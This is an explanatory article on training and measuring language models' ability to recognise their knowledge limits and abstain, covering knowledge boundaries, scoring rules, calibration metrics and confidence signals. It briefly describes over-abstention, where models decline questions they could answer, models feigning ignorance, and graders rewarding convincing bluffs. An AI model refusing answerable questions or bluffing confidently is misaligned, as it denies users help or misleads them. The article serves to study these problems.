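# Training language models to recognise and admit the limits of their knowledge

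## What does it mean for a language model to know the limits of its knowledge?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can reply fluently to almost any question, and the reply usually sounds the same whether or not the model has a reliable way of answering. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Developers can reduce hallucinations by giving a model more knowledge or better tools. They can also train it to recognise the limits of its knowledge, so that it answers when it is likely to be right and otherwise marks the answer as doubtful or declines to give one.

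A small test from May 2025 shows the problem. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. The prompt ended with "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The prompt allowed the model not to give a date, yet it gave one each time, and none of its replies indicated that the date might be wrong.

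### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again until the reply is complete. If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the same prompt should give the same reply. Chat products usually draw at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens come up. Repeated draws give the same answer when nearly all the probability is on one continuation, as with the capital of France, but can give different answers when it is spread over many dates, as can happen with a person's birthday.

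A sentence with the wrong date can be as well formed as one with the right date. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, attributes confident errors to the model predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts. A token's probability is also not the probability that a statement is true, because several wordings of one true answer can share the probability between them.

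The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous collection of text while an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The collection ends at some date, called the knowledge cutoff, and its text is not labelled as true or false. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave like an assistant.

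Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example prompts paired with the replies they want. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies and makes the better reply in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies, a scoring rule gives each a number (the reward), and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. The reward can come from a second model that predicts human ratings, or from an automatic check such as comparing a maths result with the answer key. Developers can use any of these methods to teach the model to say "I don't know", by including it in the example replies, marking it as the better reply in a pair, or rewarding it.

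Post-training adds fairly little factual knowledge. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly. The researchers concluded that models get their facts mostly from pretraining, while fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts. Anyone who trains a model to admit ignorance therefore has to fit the behaviour to what that model learned in pretraining, because one model may know the answer to a question that another can't answer.

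A model also gets information from the prompt, which is all the text sent with a request, including the question, any documents or search results, and the developer's standing instructions. Unlike the weights, the prompt changes with each request. A question about an attached contract tests how well the model uses the prompt, whereas a question about someone's birthday with nothing attached, which researchers call closed-book, tests the information stored in its weights. Models make mistakes on both kinds of question. When Kalai's team asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one D.

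### Where the knowledge boundary lies

Nobody can yet extract a list of known facts from a model's weights, so researchers define the knowledge boundary by behaviour. They ask the model the same question many times and count the right answers. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew ten answers per question from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta, and used a program to check whether each contained the correct answer. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. The model met this standard on 45% of 11,313 test questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and on 25% of a set of real Google queries.

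A model that answers a question correctly ten times out of ten has little reason to hesitate, and one that never answers it correctly has a clear case for saying "I don't know". The decision is harder when the model is right five times out of ten. It has evidently learned something, since guessing would rarely produce an obscure name that often, but a user who sees a single reply has only an even chance of getting the right answer. Cheng's rule puts such a question outside the boundary of the model's knowledge. *REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) would put it inside, because it draws sixteen answers and requires only one to be correct. The paper deals largely with reasoning problems, where one correct solution suggests that the failed attempts contained slips and that abstaining would lose an answer the model could have reached. Both rules are defensible, but they disagree about every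 question the model answers correctly only some of the time.

Sampling only a few answers to each question adds further uncertainty about what a model knows. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance that ten sampled answers will all be right. If it answers correctly 10% of the time, there is the same chance that all ten will be wrong. With sixteen answers, the chance of seeing no right answer in the second case falls to 19%.

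A language model can answer many questions correctly only some of the time. Gekhman's team put each question to PaLM 2-S after ten different sets of worked examples, using both greedy decoding and random sampling. The model's greedy answer was always right for 24% of questions and sometimes right for 23%. For another 17%, only random sampling ever produced the right answer, and for 36% neither method did. The capital of Toledo District in Belize was in the "sometimes right" group. Depending on the worked examples, the model answered Punta Gorda, which is correct, or Belmopan, the national capital. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same categories and reports far more facts in the "always right" group, 47%, but the two middle groups still hold about 38%.

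The Belize example suggests that the boundary shifts with wording. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as inside the boundary if at least one phrasing of the question gets the right answer. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), separates what a model gets right under every phrasing tried, what some phrasing could bring out of its weights, and what humans know at all. Each set contains the one before. A user who asks a question in only one wording cares mostly about the smallest set. Sixteen failures do not prove that a fact is missing from the weights. Huang and colleagues stress that their boundary holds only for the current model, number of draws and decoding settings.

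When a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, some of its right answers are lucky guesses and some of its wrong ones are only formatting failures. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal activity on questions it had answered rightly and wrongly. The two groups separated well at the extremes and overlapped in the middle. The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a given model can answer reliably and those it cannot. Where to draw it within the middle range depends on how much reliability someone needs.

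Knowing a lot and knowing the limits of that knowledge are separate abilities. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can simply decline to answer, but a model that has learned some must estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### When the question is the problem

Counting right answers requires an answer key, which some questions cannot have. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets and sorts the cases that call for abstention into six overlapping kinds. The table lists these alongside the simple case of a missing fact, with illustrative examples.

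| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | A little-known researcher's birthday | A source to consult |
| The answer may have changed since training | Who holds an office after a recent election | A current source |
| Nobody knows | Whether there is life in the Andromeda galaxy | Nothing at present |
| The situation lacks a key detail | A dog's dose in mg per kg, without the dog's weight | The missing detail |
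| The user's meaning is unclear | "How far is Springfield?" | A question back |
| The answer depends on viewpoint | Which composer was the greatest | An account of the views |
| The premise is false | Why Einstein declined his second Nobel Prize | A correction |

The question about the dog's dose is Kirichenko's own example. It is incomplete rather than unknowable, because the dose would be easy to calculate with one more number. Her team made more incomplete questions by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. A question with a false premise needs a correction, because a bare "I don't know" about Einstein's second Nobel Prize would leave the user believing that he had been offered one.

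Real questions are often hard to answer for more than one reason. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered with a term from statistics, Claude with an investment fund, and DeepSeek with "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for more context.

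Textbooks divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no further training could improve on a forecast of 50% heads. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) uses tomorrow's temperature. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data or a better source can reduce it. The difference matters for abstention, because a model that gives 50% for the coin isn't missing any knowledge and has no reason to decline to answer.

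Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division breaks down for chatbots. Specialists disagree even on simple cases. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin lands either always heads or always tails, but not which. Those who measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the remaining hypotheses disagree say it is at its maximum, while those who count the remaining hypotheses say it is close to zero. Conversation complicates the division further. Uncertainty about the dog's weight seems irreducible because no amount of training could remove it, but the model can remove it by asking the owner. For someone designing a model's behaviour, the label matters less than whether more training, a search or a question to the user would reduce the uncertainty.

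### Ways to respond, and what does not count as abstention

Faced with the birthday question, a model could answer outright with a date. It could hedge by giving a date with words or a number that mark it as uncertain. It could abstain, declining to answer because it is too unlikely to be right. It could ask which Adam Kalai the user means, or it could look the date up. It might also give a vaguer answer that it has better grounds for, such as "sometime in autumn", which would have been true. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Looking things up can also introduce uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that unreliable tools and changing environments add uncertainty that can't be estimated by inspecting the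 model.

Definitions of abstention vary, and so do the figures based on them. Kirichenko and colleagues count caveats, partial answers and remarks on what makes a question unanswerable as abstention. In *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it more broadly, as any refusal to answer, ranging from full to partial. They say a model should abstain if the question has no answer, if the model's confidence is too low, or if a reply would conflict with human values, for instance by endangering someone.

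Refusing a request because an answer could do harm is better treated separately, as safety refusal, because it does not depend on what the model knows. A model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions may be able to give them accurately. Counting that refusal as abstention would credit the model with an awareness of its limits that it has not shown. A developer could then raise the model's abstention score by making it more cautious about dangerous topics, even if it still invented people's birthdays.

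An evasive model talks around a question without answering it or admitting that it lacks an answer, so the user cannot tell whether to look elsewhere. A model feigns ignorance when it says "I don't know" to a question it can clearly answer, for a reason other than doubt, such as an instruction to conceal the answer. A model can also say "I don't know" because of over-abstention, in which training has made it so cautious that it declines questions it would have answered correctly. Cheng and colleagues call these cases "unknown knowns". A single reply does not show which of these has happened, so an evaluator has to get the model to attempt the question anyway, several times, and check whether the answers are right.

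### What "before deployment" means

A developer can try to make a system abstain by training the model, which changes its weights, or by adding a filter or prompt instructions, which leave them unchanged. After the training that Huang and colleagues describe, the model writes out its reasoning, then a short judgement of whether that reasoning is reliable, and then an answer or "I don't know", all in one pass. With the filter that Kalai and colleagues tested in their 2026 paper, the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree, and the system abstains if they do not. Adding the instruction "if you know" to the prompt did not help with DeepSeek-V3.

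"Before deployment" refers here to behaviour that developers train into a model's weights and test before they release it. In practice this mostly means post-training, since Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention during pretraining when they surveyed the field in 2024. Anyone who downloads an open model gets its trained behaviour, but not a filter that runs on the developer's servers. The trained behaviour can still change after release. In the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, further fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts eventually made the model worse at questions it could previously answer, so the results of a test before release apply only to the weights that the developer tested.

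## How are calibration and abstention measured?

To compare models before release, developers have to score their right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Which model scores best depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, so developers first have to set the penalty for a wrong answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

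p − (1 − p) × L

points. Abstaining earns nothing, so answering pays only when this average is above zero, which means that p must exceed L/(1 + L). That value is the correctness threshold, t. With no penalty (L = 0), t is 0 and any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 puts it at 75%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. A blind guess at a birthday is right about one time in 365, so it gains a sliver of a point under the first rule and loses nearly the full penalty under the others.

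A tester who wants a confidence threshold of t should set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues contains this formula but mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, when the correct value is 3.

C. K. Chow worked out the rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) presents it, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, and the system should reject whenever its most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. This threshold is the same as t. Abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + L points less, so scaling the loss for an error to 1 makes c equal to 1/(1 + L) and 1 − c equal to t.

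To follow the rule, a system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80% threshold, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 88% or above 96%. A model could therefore abstain well without being able to state an accurate probability.

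The rule treats every wrong answer as equally harmful, but real mistakes vary in the harm they do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than getting a lift's capacity limit wrong. A single value of L approximates the typical harm from an error in a given use.

### Two models on the same hundred questions

Model A answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 30. The table gives the common measures for both.

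| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Coverage | answered ÷ all questions | 100% | 70% |
| Selective risk | wrong ÷ answered | 40% | 21% |
| Accuracy when answering | right ÷ answered | 60% | 79% |
| F-score | harmonic mean of the two accuracies | 60% | 65% |
| Right minus wrong (L = 1, t = 50%) | right − wrong | +20 | +40 |
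| Utility at t = 75% (L = 3) | right − 3 × wrong | −60 | +10 |
| Utility at t = 90% (L = 9) | right − 9 × wrong | −300 | −80 |

Model A is more accurate, but model B scores better on every measure that takes account of wrong answers. B is the better choice for anyone who would penalise a wrong answer by more than 0.2, a fifth of the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 9, both models score worse than one that never answers.

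Utility is often reported per question, and on more than one scale. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same outcomes. All these scales reward the same decisions but produce different totals. At a threshold t of 75%, model A scores −0.60 per question with the penalty of 3, +0.60 on Kalai's scale and −0.15 on Terven's. On any scale, the useful comparison is with a model that always abstains, which scores 0, 0.75 and 0 respectively.

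Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, writes the gain over always abstaining, on Kalai's scale, as

coverage × (accuracy when answering − t).

B is therefore worth consulting at any threshold below 79%, and A at any threshold below 60%. A model can score below zero because it can answer few questions correctly, or because it can answer a fair number but is poor at selecting which ones to answer. Moon tested small open models that scored worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%, but these models got only 35% to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer all of them. One way to separate the two causes is to calculate what the model would have scored with perfect selection. If A had abstained on exactly the 40 questions it got wrong, it would have scored +60 at every penalty.

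The F-score has a subtler flaw, which is that it can encourage guessing. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) warned of this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which used the F-score for SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. An extra answer raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Model B, with an F-score of 65%, could therefore raise it with guesses that are only 33% likely to be right. To avoid this problem, Wei's team recommended a single score that applies a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

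None of these figures shows whether B's 30 abstentions were wise. Suppose B has the same knowledge as A, so that when an evaluator makes it attempt those questions, it gets 5 right and 25 wrong. Three measures from the survey by Wen and colleagues then apply:

- Abstention precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, here 25 of 30, or 83%.
- Abstention recall is the share of would-be errors that the model avoided, here 25 of 40, or 63%.
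- The over-abstention rate is the share of questions within the model's reach that it declined, here 5 of 60, or 8%.

These results depend on which questions the evaluator thinks the model should abstain from answering. If the evaluator labels all 100 questions "answerable" because each has an answer in the key, the same 30 abstentions all count as mistakes. Precision drops to zero and the over-abstention rate rises to 30%.

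### Rival definitions of the hallucination rate

Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" to mean the share of all questions answered wrongly, which is 40% for A and 15% for B. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist knowledge, divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it abstained from or got only partly right. By that definition, A's rate is 100% (40 of 40) and B's is 33% (15 of 45).

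The first rate falls when a model learns more facts, even if it still guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The second is meant to isolate the guessing, but it can be high even when wrong answers are rare. A model with 99 right answers and one wrong answer has a hallucination rate of 1% by the first definition and 100% by the second. Kalai and colleagues report SimpleQA results for two OpenAI models from 2025 that resemble A and B. One, o4-mini, was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The other, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. Their hallucination rates are 75% and 26% by the first definition, and 99% and 33% by the second, so a rate can't be compared with others unless its denominator is given.

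Both rates are 0% for a model that always abstains. Its right-minus-wrong score is also 0, which can be competitive on a hard test. Jackson and colleagues, who rank models by this score, note that a model abstaining on every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. Such a model's selective risk is undefined, because the formula divides zero errors by zero answers.

### Scoring confidence as a number

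Recording only whether a model answers loses information, since it may be 76% sure of one answer and 99% sure of another. Many evaluations therefore record the model's confidence in each answer. Wei and colleagues asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage. As a second measure, they asked it the same question 100 times and counted how often it gave its most frequent answer.

A model is calibrated if, for every q, a share q of the answers it gives with confidence q are right. The standard comparison is with a weather forecaster. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician A. P. Dawid's requirement that it rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise at every other percentage. A weaker requirement is that the average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

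Since an evaluator has only so many answers, the usual check sorts them into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. A reliability diagram plots the average confidence in each bin against the share of answers that were right. Points on the diagonal indicate calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence. Each bin's gap is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, and its weight is the share of answers it contains.

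Suppose model A states 90% confidence on the 70 questions that B would answer and 50% on the 30 that B would decline. A is right on 55 of the first group (79%) and 5 of the second (17%), so it is overconfident in both. The gaps are about 11 and 33 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.33 ≈ 0.18.

Wide bins can hide calibration errors. For example, a model might state 20% confidence on every answer it gets right and 80% on every answer it gets wrong, with equal numbers of each. If all the answers share one bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 50%, so the ECE is zero, but if the two confidence levels fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.8.

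If A said "60%" after every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated with any number of bins, because 60% of its answers are right. But its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. That requires discrimination, meaning how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The Brier score takes account of both properties. It is the average of (q − y)², where q is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. When the confidences take only a few values, it splits exactly into three parts:

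Brier score = calibration term − resolution + a × (1 − a).

Here a is the overall accuracy. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each level and the overall accuracy, so it is large when the model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones. For A, the calculation is 0.042 − 0.080 + 0.240 = 0.202.

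The log score is the average of −ln q for right answers and −ln(1 − q) for wrong ones. Lower scores are again better. It penalises extreme overconfidence much more heavily, and a single wrong answer with 100% confidence makes it infinite.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score, if the true probability is p and the model reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. Replacing the square with the absolute difference between q and y would break this property. A model with a 70% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.42 for reporting 70%, and a better 0.30 for reporting 100%. ECE isn't proper either, as the trick of always saying "60%" shows.

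Moon notes that proper scores are mixtures of the scores at individual thresholds. If a user accepts an answer only when its stated confidence exceeds t, then on Terven's scale accepting a wrong answer loses t points and rejecting a right one gives up 1 − t. Averaging that loss over every threshold from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the squared error in the Brier score. The log score comes from the same calculation with more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. A proper score is therefore suitable when a developer does not know how cautious future users will need the model to be. If the developer does know, utility at a single t is suitable.

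### Ranking answers from most to least trustworthy

The usual measure of discrimination alone is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means no discrimination. Model A has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,375 pairs and the two tie in 950, so the AUROC is (1,375 + 950/2) / 2,400 ≈ 0.77.

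The next table compares three sets of confidences that A could give for the same 100 answers. The second set replaces each confidence A stated with the share of answers at that confidence that were correct.

| Confidence A states | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 50% | 0.18 | 0.202 | 0.611 | 0.77 |
| 79% or 17% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.499 | 0.77 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.50 |

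The miscalibrated confidences in the first row do better on both proper scores than the perfectly calibrated ones in the third, because they contain information about which answers are wrong. Correcting the first row's confidences improves both scores further but does not change the AUROC, because it does not change how the answers rank by confidence.

Terven and colleagues saw the same thing with Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. They asked the model whether each of its own trivia answers was correct and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. Fitting a simple correction on 500 other questions cut the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779. A better Brier score therefore doesn't prove that a model has become better at spotting its errors. AUROC, in turn, doesn't measure whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. A model that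 states 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has a perfect AUROC, but its confidence wouldn't warn users of mistakes unless they knew where to set the cut-off.

Confidence scores become an abstention policy when a system withholds every answer that scores below a set cut-off. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* describes such a system as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and another that returns 1 to release it or 0 to say "I don't know". Coverage is the average of the second function. Lowering the cut-off increases coverage and usually increases selective risk, because the extra answers are less certain. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

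The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage. If A releases only its 90%-confidence answers, it becomes model B, with 70% coverage and 21% risk. If it releases every answer, it has 100% coverage and 40% risk. Two reference curves help interpret the first point. If A's confidence were random, its risk would be about 40% at any coverage. If A were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, its risk would be zero up to 60% coverage and 14% at 70%. B's 21% risk is much closer to this ideal 14% than to the 40% expected from random confidence.

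The area under this curve averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. But it depends on knowledge as well as self-knowledge, because a model that knows more will have a smaller area even if its confidence is random. Many users need just one point on the curve. The goal in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) is the highest coverage that keeps selective risk within a set limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built a version for neural networks in which the user chooses the limit and the system rejects as many inputs as it must to stay within it. B's policy would meet a limit of 25%, but B would have to answer fewer questions to meet a limit of 20%.

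Selective risk becomes unstable when a system answers very few questions. At a threshold of 85%, the corrected confidence filter that Terven and colleagues tested released answers to only two of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so the selective risk was 0%. On a second set of 500 questions, it released one answer, which was wrong, so the risk was 100%. A plain average across thresholds gives too much weight to those with few answers. On the trivia questions, the filter's risk was 23% at a threshold of 65% and 0% at 85%, which average to 11.5%. Terven's team instead divided the total errors by the total answers and got 23%.

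A model that has learned to say "I don't know" without giving a confidence supplies only one point, not a curve. Evaluators can get more points by stating in the question how right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are scored (an open rubric), then varying the penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Evaluators can test for this by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

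### Deciding what counts as right, wrong or an abstention

All these formulas start from counts of graded replies, so a person or program has to grade the replies first. The simplest method is exact match, in which a program tidies up the spelling and punctuation and looks for the reply in a list of accepted answers. It tends to reject right answers in unexpected wording. When Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 replies with help from ChatGPT, 40 that exact match had marked wrong turned out to be right, and all 64 that it had marked right were right. The team had picked the replies to cover different kinds of case, so these counts do not give an overall error rate, but they do show that exact match errs mainly by rejecting right answers.

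Heavy penalties for wrong answers magnify grading mistakes. At a penalty of 9, marking one right answer as wrong lowers a model's score by 10 points. If 5 of B's 15 answers marked wrong were right but unusually worded, its score at that penalty would be −30 instead of −80.

Most recent tests use a second language model to grade each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. Moon compared a grading model and a program using fixed rules with human-checked labels on 240 replies. The model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies and the program on 83.8%, and two of Moon's planned comparisons came out differently under the fixed rules. Kalai and colleagues warn that grading models may occasionally pass a wrong but convincing bluff, which would reward the behaviour that an abstention test is supposed to discourage.

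The answer key can also be wrong. Wei's team had another person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the test's questions were faulty, for instance because reputable sources gave different dates. Even a perfect model would seem to get up to 3% of the questions wrong, so the test could not confirm that a stated confidence of 99% was justified.

Abstentions are harder to grade than answers because models often abstain without saying that they do not know. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. If the model tells the user to look it up online, the reply counts as "not attempted", even though the model never admits to not knowing. Naming Weghorst and adding "I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" counts as incorrect, because the hedge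 does not cancel the false claim. Naming only Weghorst counts as correct with or without a hedge, so the grades do not record whether the model expressed its doubt. Wen and colleagues suggest scoring replies that combine an abstention with an answer as a weighted sum of the two, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

Other tests define abstention differently. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test modelled on SimpleQA, has a narrower "not attempted" category so that invalid refusals get no credit. When the model answered directly, Terven's team accepted only the exact reply "IDK" as an abstention, and they counted empty or cut-off replies as errors. They would therefore have marked a suggestion to look the answer up as an error, although it counts as an abstention under Wei's rules.

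Moon measured how much the scoring method can matter by scoring OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in two ways at a threshold of 75%. In the first, a grading model judged from the content of each reply whether it was an abstention. In the second, a reply counted as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a recognised phrase for declining, and the answers came from a separate run in which the model had to answer every question. The scores differed by 0.309 points per question, and the rule for recognising abstentions accounted for 0.273 of that.

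## Do models carry a usable signal of what they know?

A model can learn to abstain on the right questions only if its output or inner workings differ between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. Researchers have looked for such a signal in the model's judgement of its own answers, in the agreement among its answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in its activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. All three predict errors better than chance. It is less certain that they reflect self-knowledge, because a model could also predict many of its errors by recognising which questions are hard for any model.

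### The model's judgement of its own answers

Anthropic ran the best-known early tests on its own models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". They called the probability the model gave to "(A) True" P(True). The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, maths word problems, programming and guessing the last word of a passage. Across these tasks, the largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

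Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50%. Twenty examples improved the calibration, and the model judged short answers better if it first saw five of its own attempts at the question. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models than at judging their own, presumably because the mistakes a model makes are ones it also rates as plausible.

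The team also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would be right, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share of right answers as the target, so 20 right answers gave a target of 67%. They fine-tuned the network with an extra output for the prediction. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. The predictions also reflected information in the prompt, although the training had used only bare questions. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of being right. With a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, the prediction rose to 78%.

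The predictions were less reliable on other subjects. The table gives the largest model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

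After training only on trivia, the model ranked arithmetic problems well but was poorly calibrated on them, with a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 after the broader training. On the last-word task, it gave low predictions for almost every item.

Most of these models had been through pretraining only. A version that Anthropic had also trained with reinforcement learning looked badly miscalibrated, but flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this on three tests. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, a newer chat model released by OpenAI in 2024, multiple-choice questions based on SimpleQA and used the probability of its chosen option as its confidence. Its probabilities needed even stronger flattening, after which confidence and accuracy differed by about 5 percentage points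 on average, and the AUROC was 0.90. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reached an AUROC of only 0.62. Post-training can therefore distort a model's probabilities and still leave them useful for ranking answers by how likely they are to be correct, but how useful varies greatly between models.

### Agreement among repeated answers

If a model has no reliable way of reaching an answer, repeated draws tend to differ. A simple count of different replies exaggerates the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. Their method has three steps:

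1. Draw several answers to the same question. The main experiments used ten.
2. Ask another language model whether each answer implies the other, given the question. Two answers go into the same group only if the implication holds in both directions.
3. Work out the share p of answers in each group, and add up −p × ln p over the groups. The total is the semantic entropy.

One of the paper's examples is the cancer drug sotorasib, which targets the mutant protein KRAS G12C. When asked what the drug targets, a model sometimes gave that answer and sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. Suppose five sampled answers were as follows.

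| Meaning | Sampled answers | p | −p × ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | "KRAS G12C"; "It targets KRAS G12C"; "The G12C mutant of KRAS" | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| KRAS G12D | "KRAS G12D" | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| EGFR | "It blocks EGFR" | 0.2 | 0.322 |

The semantic entropy is 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and 1.61 if all five meant different things. Without grouping the answers by meaning, the entropy would be 1.61, since no two answers have the same wording. It would still be 1.61 if all five meant G12C.

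This calculation weights every sampled answer equally. The standard version weights answers by the probability the model gave them, but the equal-weight version performed about as well and needs only the text of the answers.

Farquhar's team tested six open models from 2023 on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without the grouping and 0.70 for P(True). P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and the 0.78 that Terven's team later measured with Qwen3-14B fits that trend.

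The grouping step can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put the answers in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

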